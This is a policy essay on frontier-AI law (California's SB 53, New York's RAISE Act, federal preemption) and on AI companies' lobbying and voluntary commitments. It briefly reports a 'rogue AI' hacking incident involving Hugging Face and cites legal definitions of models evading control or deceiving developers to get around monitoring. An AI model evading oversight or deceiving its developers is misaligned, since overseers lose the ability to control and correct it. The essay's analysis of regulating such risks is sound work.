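Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) traces key elements of SB 53 to the expert group's report. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's copy of the text, a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains or starts to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common ownership.

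A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

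The framework must describe, among other things:

- the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and how it tests for them;
- its safeguards, and how it decides whether they are good enough for release or extensive internal use;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects unreleased weights;
- how it manages risks from its own use of the model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

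These subjects closely match the company frameworks of 2023. The legislature acknowledged in the law's opening findings that major developers had already established such frameworks as "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments, including how much outsiders were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. These duties apply only to frontier models, so even large developers do not have to publish reports on models below the compute threshold.

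Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents and report a serious danger or a violation. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer whose job does not involve these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

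Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, far less than the EU Act's maximum fine for a large company. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish a report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so. The attorney general might still be able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

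### The first disputes under SB 53

In the framework it published under SB 53 in May 2026, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from tier one to tier three in four categories, including loss of control. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company had released GPT-5.6, a preview of it and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these ratings.

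OpenAI had tested its new models under a different policy, the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53, and no court has ruled on this. The accusation looks fairly strong, because the law requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise the resulting assessments when it releases a frontier model. OpenAI's best defence may be that it did the required assessments under another name, though that would be difficult to show for loss of control.

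The Hugging Face attack exposed a different weakness in SB 53's reporting rules. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet the reporting threshold. Under the law, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

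Shortly before they passed the bill, legislators narrowed these definitions by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The analysis also lists late amendments that lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. These changes help to explain why Bonta's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law on its cover but not SB 53. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

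### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced most of it with rules modelled on SB 53.

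| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as amended, in force from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations, and revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Limit on risk | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None beyond the company's own framework | None beyond the company's own framework |
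| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California and created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But both states dropped a legal limit on risk and relied on companies' own frameworks.

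### When a company weakens its framework

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework not to release a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon until outside experts have spent 100 hours trying and failing to defeat the model's safeguards. A competitor then launches a similar model, and the developer decides that 20 hours will be enough.

Before SB 53, the company could have changed the number on its website without telling anyone, or kept it there and ignored it. If the company had ignored the number, the FTC might have sued, but the agency would have had to show that the promise was likely to affect customers' decisions.

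Under SB 53, a company that promises 100 hours of testing breaks the law if it stops after 20. The attorney general doesn't have to show that a customer was misled. But the company can lawfully change the number first and then release the model. It must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of the change, so the model could be in use for several weeks before the public sees the new number. The report published with the release must still summarise the company's risk assessment. The law doesn't set a standard for the justification, so it might be enough for the company to say that its competitors test less.

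If the law itself required 100 hours of testing, the company would break the law by releasing the model after 20 hours, even if it had changed its framework first. But legislators would have to choose the number, and a better testing method might make it pointless a year later. SB 1047 avoided this by requiring reasonable care. A court would have decided whether 20 hours was careful enough, and the attorney general could have used the company's earlier promise of 100 hours as evidence that it was not.

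The EU's arrangement is also stricter than SB 53 because Article 55 would still require the company to assess and reduce the risk, even if its new framework did not.

### An end to silent retreat, or a rule the company writes itself?

Supporters of laws like SB 53 point out that companies can no longer abandon their safety rules without telling anyone. The laws also give employees and watchdogs a text to compare with what a company does. The Midas Project could make its accusation because OpenAI had written down four categories and three tiers. Legislators do not have to choose technical standards that may soon be out of date.

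The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's main weakness. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," he told Fortune. A company can get into trouble for leaving out an exact rating it promised, but it is almost impossible to catch one breaking a promise to "consider risks appropriately." Lawyers who followed the OpenAI dispute may well advise their clients to write vaguer frameworks.

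The law limits this a little by requiring a framework to cover ten subjects and barring a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows the framework. But a developer can satisfy both rules by truthfully describing weak safeguards. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, and the law would not have required it to keep that promise.

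SB 53 therefore works well when companies break their promises, but poorly when the promises themselves are too weak. A legal minimum, such as SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, would address weak promises, and the state could still require companies to publish and follow their own stricter rules.

### The fight over federal preemption

Congress could override these state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters argued that AI companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress would remove the states' rules without replacing them. A revised version in the Senate tied the restriction to federal funding, but on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill also failed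 that December.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot override one without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

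By late 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the states' rules on frontier developers, though the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act would both override at least some of them. The argument about developers facing 50 sets of rules is somewhat weaker now that New York has largely copied California, but the two states still have different deadlines and penalties.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, and California can let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal rule on reporting incidents. Preemption would probably have less effect on the lawsuits against OpenAI, because the Great American AI Act is aimed at laws that specifically regulate AI development, while Bonta and the nonprofits rely on general laws that apply to every business in California.

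## What companies asked lawmakers for

Companies covered by these laws also tried to shape them. This is not improper, and legislators often need the help because a developer knows more about its models than they do. But a company may ask for one thing at a public hearing and another in a letter to officials. In June 2023, documents from Brussels made it possible to compare what OpenAI had asked for in public with what it had asked of officials.

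### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

Time magazine obtained the documents from the European Commission through freedom of information requests and published its findings six days after Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. They worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. They had some reason to worry, because the French presidency's draft from May 2022 covered any such system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose.

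In September 2022, OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page paper. It conceded that people could use GPT-3 in high-risk ways, but argued that the model was not a high-risk system "by itself". OpenAI wanted the EU to:

- avoid classifying general-purpose systems, such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as high-risk by default;
- drop a proposed amendment that would have made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, and rely on labelling instead;
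- let companies update their systems quickly for safety reasons, without waiting for a long official assessment;
- exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check.

OpenAI supported the first request by describing its own safety measures, which included a ban on generating images of specific people. The company called its approach "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights organisation, summed up the argument as "trust us to self-regulate".

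Parliament's text of June 2023 matched at least three of the requests. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group. The text did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, it left out the amendment on human-looking content, and it exempted systems that only assist a human decision. The final Act has a similar exemption.

The match between OpenAI's paper and Parliament's text does not prove that OpenAI was responsible for the text. Slovenia had proposed leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act seven months before OpenAI's first meeting with the Commission, and Google and Microsoft had lobbied for lighter duties too. OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, but the matching text came from Parliament. OpenAI may have lobbied members of Parliament as well, but the Commission's files would not show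 that. Parliament also gave every foundation model developer a long list of new duties that OpenAI had not requested in 2022, although a spokesperson told Time that the company supported the separate category for these models.

The timing makes OpenAI's influence on the Council's position more plausible. Three months after receiving the company's paper, the governments agreed that the high-risk requirements would not apply directly to general-purpose systems. Proving influence would still require a draft that copied OpenAI's wording, or an official who remembered changing the text because of the paper.

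Time contrasted these requests with Altman's public calls for regulation. The contrast is weaker than it looks because OpenAI wrote the paper before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified in the Senate. A company can consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and licensing for much more capable models. In its reply to Time, OpenAI stressed how much the Act and the technology had changed since 2022.

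A remark by Altman in May 2023 is harder to reconcile with his testimony. Eight days after asking senators for a licensing agency, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, accused him of attempted blackmail. Two days after the remark, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. If he meant to pressure Parliament, the remark had little visible effect, since members adopted the duties for foundation models three weeks later.

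### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the open letter

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had an advantage over OpenAI in Paris and Berlin because the French and German governments wanted a European competitor to the American developers. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that a language model is more like a programming language than a finished product, and that safety rules should apply to the products people build with it. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, warned that the Act could kill the company. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also wanted the EU to regulate uses of the technology rather than the technology itself. France, Germany and Italy took much the same position in their joint paper in November.

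A young company has more trouble paying for lawyers and testers than Google does. This was a better argument against Parliament's plan to give every developer the same duties than against Spain's tiers, which would have spared developers whose models were well behind the frontier. Mistral's first model, released that September, was far too small for the upper tier.

In February 2024, less than three months after the political deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of Parliament felt misled because they had often heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative. The partnership shows that a rule written to protect a European developer could also benefit its American partner. It is not evidence that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying, and the investment was small for both companies.

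On 30 June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies such as Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken published an open letter against the European Parliament's version of the AI Act. Cédric O helped organise it. The executives warned that the rules for foundation models would bring heavy compliance costs and liability risks and might drive innovative companies abroad. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body that could adapt them.

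Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, replied that the signatories could not have read the text carefully, because it already gave industry a role in setting standards. The letter is also surprising because most of these companies used AI models rather than training frontier models themselves, so the duties Parliament proposed would have required their suppliers to give them information they needed. They seem to have worried more about losing access to good models, or about the duties applying to their own software.

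### Microsoft and Google on licensing

In the United States, Microsoft supported Altman's most demanding proposal. On 25 May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, published a plan to require licences for highly capable models and for the large data centres that run them. Microsoft owned such data centres and was OpenAI's largest investor. Google, however, told the Commerce Department in June that it preferred existing regulators, with technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to a new agency for AI.

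According to Perrigo, however, Microsoft and Google had both argued in Brussels that the AI Act's strictest requirements should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes, not on the often larger companies that build general-purpose systems.

### Three aims that are easy to confuse

The companies' requests served at least three different aims, though people often describe them all as lobbying against regulation, or all as regulatory capture.

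A company may want no binding rule, or one so general that it changes nothing. It may accept a rule that applies only to others, such as a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on the company's model. Or it may welcome a strict rule for itself because the rule would burden its rivals more.

This last aim makes economic sense where compliance has a fixed cost. A $2 million audit takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Vipra and Korinek (2023) found in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models already favoured a few large developers, because training is very expensive and serving one more customer is cheap. They warned that these companies might lobby strategically to keep newcomers out. They expected much more intense competition among less capable models,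 so a licensing requirement that also covered those models would harm competition most there.

| Company or group | Request | Aim that the request fits best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | No high-risk status for general-purpose systems by default | A rule for someone else |
| Microsoft and Google, in the EU | Strictest duties for companies that apply AI to high-risk uses | A rule for someone else |
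| IBM, May 2023 | Rules for particular uses of AI | A rule for someone else, though IBM also sells such uses |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha, 2023 | Rules for products, not for models | A rule for someone else |
| Signatories of the open letter, June 2023 | Broad principles only | Close to no rule |
| Google, in the US, June 2023 | Existing regulators instead of a new agency | No new rule for models as such |
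| OpenAI and Microsoft, in the US, May 2023 | Licences for the most capable models | Possibly a rule that large firms can bear more easily |

The table groups the requests by their likely effect, which does not establish the companies' motives. Mensch may sincerely have believed that product makers are better placed to prevent harm, as many scholars do. Licensing fits its category only loosely, because Altman also asked Congress to exempt small companies and open-source projects. A licence required only of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would do little to keep a start-up out of the market, though it could discourage the start-up from growing.

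### Have technology firms sought barriers to entry?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies often want regulation because it protects them from competitors. Most people who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture mean this, but the research more strongly supports a different worry.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture more broadly, as industry influence that produces a policy harmful to the public interest, whether the policy is too weak or too strict. The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and none was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

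Experts named agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 of the interviews. They named direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13, influence through academic research in ten, and control over information in nine. One expert thought that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House pledges had essentially set the agenda for regulation. Two others independently mentioned Cédric O's move from government to Mistral.

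Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, and two of them were sceptical of the idea. One thought that developers had not yet earned enough from their products to care about protecting them. The other thought that companies did not need a legal barrier to entry when a training run could cost a billion dollars.

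These interviews are a good source for what informed observers believed in early 2024, but they cannot show whether a dinner or a briefing changed a law. The numbers show how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how often companies used it, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Nobody from the companies could confirm or dispute the accounts. Most interviewees did not think that US policy was already captured.

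Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, claims that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades. He expects regulated companies to influence their regulators, but he is at least as worried that groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, would use a central regulator to slow the technology down.

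Ball offers little evidence for such a sweeping claim, mainly an article on how Amazon grew by working around existing competition law. There are also counterexamples. In 2021, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg proposed that Congress protect large platforms from lawsuits only if they ran systems to find illegal content, which Facebook already did. But Ball's claim fits most of the AI requests of 2023, when companies usually asked for lighter duties or for duties that fell on others. The charge of capture can also be self-interested, since investors in small AI companies have good commercial reasons to call a licensing requirement a plot by the market leaders.

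### What news articles and public comments reveal

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 patterns of corporate capture, which they had drawn from earlier research and media reports. The articles dated from 2023 to 2025 and appeared around the time of the EU's trilogues on the Act or of one of three international AI summits, which Britain, South Korea and France hosted. The researchers found 249 cases. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law, for example on copyright and privacy.

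The study shows that these arguments were widespread while the EU was settling its rules, but not how much they mattered. Journalists report conflicts and public statements, so the news articles it studied may never mention a quiet meeting that changed a clause. The method also counts a claim that regulation stifles innovation as an instance of capture, although some people who say this believe it and some rules do stifle innovation. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers acknowledged that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

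US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule, and anyone can read them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the evidence that each commenter cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, the opposite of what we would expect if companies were overwhelming officials with technical material. The study found little support for the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. However, companies that can get private meetings may not put their best arguments in public comments.

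### Safety research as an argument against law

Companies can also influence the law through their technical work. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that AI safety techniques can help to change the law. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 work on file-sharing software, which distinguished between changing a law, usually by lobbying, and avoiding it, as file-sharing programs were designed to do with copyright law.

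In their safety frameworks, companies present model evaluations as rigorous enough to determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but when legislators propose binding rules, the same companies describe the science of testing as immature. OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risks were "nascent", and in 2024 Anthropic gave the same reason for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early". This makes more research seem like the sensible next step, and voluntary frameworks remain in place while it continues.

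Yew and Judge make a similar argument about open models. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, saying it was important for innovation, and the final Act included exemptions for it. Yew and Judge also argue that alignment techniques in which one AI system supervises another can distract regulators from the people who do the work and make it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

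They do not claim that the techniques fail, or that companies developed them in bad faith. This caution is important because evaluations were immature in 2023, as independent researchers also said. A company can honestly think a test is good enough for its own decisions but too crude for a court to rely on. The argument is most persuasive when a company cites uncertainty to oppose legal duties but never to limit its own releases.

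### The companies divide over California

The large developers had sounded fairly similar in 2023, but they divided over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, pointed out that Altman had told Congress fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". He had asked for a federal agency, so OpenAI did not strictly contradict itself. But Congress was not close to creating one, so rejecting state law in the meantime meant, in practice, asking for no binding rule.

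Anthropic told legislators in July 2024 that it would support the bill only if they amended it. In August, legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Wiener said publicly that he had accepted suggestions from Anthropic. This is much better evidence of influence than the similarities in Brussels, because the request, the change and the acknowledgment are all public. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The AI Now Institute called this a hedged statement from a company that had dragged its feet.

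A year later, Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said that it and other leading developers already published safety frameworks, and that the bill would hold all of them to this standard. It said that without a law, developers might have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure. It also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies.

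In 2024, one of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, since it then has little extra to pay while its competitors have to catch up. That explains why supporting SB 53 would cost Anthropic little. The competitors that had to catch up were companies such as Meta and xAI. The law mostly exempts start-ups, so this strategy doesn't make it a barrier to them.

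In August 2025, OpenAI asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to let developers meet the state's requirements by following the EU's code of practice or making a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over a Massachusetts bill in 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic praised the state Senate's version for raising safety standards, while OpenAI objected to its AI provisions and suggested a requirement like the one in an Illinois bill.

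### Rival money in the 2026 elections

By then the disagreement had reached election campaigns through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and campaigned for light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. These details come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

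*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total at $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The result shows, at most, that money can help defeat a particular legislator, and it is weak evidence of what voters wanted from AI law.

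Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election and spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, and most of the Republicans they backed in close races lost. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised new data centres. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

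Campaign spending, or the promise of it, can influence lawmakers in ways that election results don't show. In 2023, Andreessen and Horowitz's investment firm did no more than announce that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. One expert told Wei and colleagues that many elected officials took this as a sign of opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide to leave AI safety to someone else.

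### Anthropic's leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly urged Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

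In October, the criticism was nearly the opposite. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates found it too weak. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, and the thresholds were much the same as in SB 53 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the department could suspend a model first and the developer would have to appeal.

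*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) identified two more weaknesses. Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer developers the least demanding audit. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could tighten the rules later. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the bill would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to restrict a frontier model.

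Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. But he thought the draft could end the chance to pass stronger regulation.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's published ideas as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law. He admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned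 AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

The draft is unusually good evidence because it lets readers compare what Anthropic said in public with what it gave legislators. Anthropic asked for a binding rule on itself, including a federal power to block models, which no statute now provides. But it had told Congress not to override state laws unless the federal replacement was rigorous, and a law with self-certified evaluators and no power to set standards hardly meets that condition.

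### Two plans to slow down

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a stricter law than the leaked draft. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

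Stigler's theory gives that charge only limited support. The waiting period would affect the leading developers most, since a start-up without a frontier model would have no release to delay. Resident evaluators would be a heavier burden for a small company, so the case for the charge depends largely on which companies the law would cover. Critics on the other side object that Amodei opposes a general pause.

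On 30 November Altman and Brockman suggested that developers agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested using perplexity, a measure that Kaplan criticised a few days later. Brockman had by then been one of the main funders of a campaign for light regulation for more than a year. The two positions are consistent, because companies would set the limits by agreement, and no court could enforce them unless a legislature wrote them into law.

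## Whether voluntary action holds off stricter law

A company that wants to avoid a strict law can lobby against it, or it can do part of what the law would require and hope that people stop asking for the rest. Economists and political scientists have studied the second method mainly in environmental policy, and hardly any of their evidence concerns AI. But their work explains when the method should succeed, and the record of 2023 can be checked against that explanation.

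### When a campaign stops being worthwhile

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett 1998, published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) models the problem as a three-stage game. Polluting companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they campaign, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the outcome determines how much more the companies must clean up. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

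Before they can campaign, consumers have to find out how the pollution affects them, learn which remedies would work and agree on a strategy. They stay out of politics if

Uᴺ(Z) ≥ Uᴵ(Z) − f

Here Z is the size of the voluntary clean-up, and f is the fixed cost of organising. Uᴺ is consumers' well-being if they accept the clean-up and do nothing more. Uᴵ is their well-being if they campaign, after paying for their lobbying.

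Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and organising a campaign for it would cost 30. The campaign would bring a net gain of 70, so a voluntary step worth 70 seems enough to prevent it.

In the model, a voluntary step worth only what the public would gain from campaigning without it is usually a little too small to prevent a campaign, because the step also makes campaigning more attractive. The public would start from cleaner factories, end up with stricter limits overall and need to spend less on lobbying. If a campaign is worth 100 and costs 30 when companies do nothing, the public gains 70 by campaigning. But a step worth 80 raises the value of the campaign to 110, so the public gets 80 whether or not it campaigns. The companies therefore have to offer 80.

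Companies will act voluntarily only if it costs them less than a political fight. If voluntary action costs them 50, while the law would cost 60 and the lobbying another 15, they save 25.

If the cost of organising rose from 30 to 65, a step worth only about 40 would be enough to prevent a campaign. At 100, the companies would not need to offer anything, because nobody would campaign. A lower cost of organising therefore forces companies to offer more. But if it falls too far, the necessary step may cost more than the fight, and the companies may stop offering anything and risk legislation instead.

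When a group of companies could prevent a law by cleaning up voluntarily, each would like the others to pay for the clean-up. Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can prevent a law in more situations if they coordinate. They conclude that competition law should allow industries to agree on voluntary pollution limits.

### When everyone gains

In the example, the public ends up with 80 instead of 70, and the companies lose 50 instead of 75. Maxwell and colleagues prove that whenever companies forestall a law, both sides do better than they would in a campaign against companies that had done nothing voluntarily. The result holds if lobbying by one side has little effect on how much the other side's next dollar achieves.

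That is a fairly low standard, because the paper also shows that the political contest produces less pollution control than would be best for society. Consumers far outnumber companies, so each consumer is more tempted to leave the campaigning to others. A voluntary step can therefore be better for the public than the law consumers would have won, but still fall well short of the best level of pollution control.

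The result also depends on the model's assumption that companies cannot undo their voluntary steps, for example because they have built cleaner technology into their factories. A promise about AI testing is much easier to reverse. Anthropic's promise of a unilateral pause lasted less than two and a half years. If the public gives up its campaign and the company later drops its promise, the public has to organise again and may find that its supporters have moved on.

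### Evidence from toxic chemicals

Maxwell and colleagues tested part of their theory on American factories' unregulated releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. A 1986 law had required companies to report their releases, and the government first published the figures in 1989, which made it much easier for campaigners to learn who was polluting.

The researchers compared states by the amount released per dollar of goods shipped from the main polluting industries. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Because pollution might itself affect who joins these groups or where their members live, the researchers used membership levels predicted from other characteristics, such as education and voting. States with higher predicted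 membership had significantly lower releases.

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. The programme was voluntary and had no penalties for failure, similar to the White House's AI pledges. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% over the next three years, compared with 22% for other chemicals on the public register. The agency may have chosen chemicals that were easier to cut, so the programme may not account for the whole difference.

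The results support the idea that companies restrain themselves more when they fear a law. Other explanations are possible, since educated, environmentally minded residents can also put pressure on a factory as customers, employees or neighbours. Even if fear of a law explains the results, the study covers only half of the theory, because it does not show that a legislature would have acted if the companies had not.

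Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add time and activists to the problem. Companies in their model can regulate themselves to end or avoid a boycott, or to keep a regulator away. Activist campaigns benefit activists and hurt companies when there is no active regulator, but the effect reverses when there is one, because companies can then use self-regulation to escape a public rule. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. Egorov and Harstad think their model fits the difference between the United States, which has more activism and self-regulation, and Europe, which has more public regulation. The AI rules of 2023 followed the same pattern, but they add little support for a theory designed with that pattern in mind.

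### Do company promises change what people want?

The theory depends on people asking for less law once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this assumption in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, where "preempt" means forestall. In experiments, they presented American voters, environmental activists and government officials with companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much government regulation the participants still wanted. According to a later paper by Dana and Nadler, the study covered six environmental issues, including a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink.

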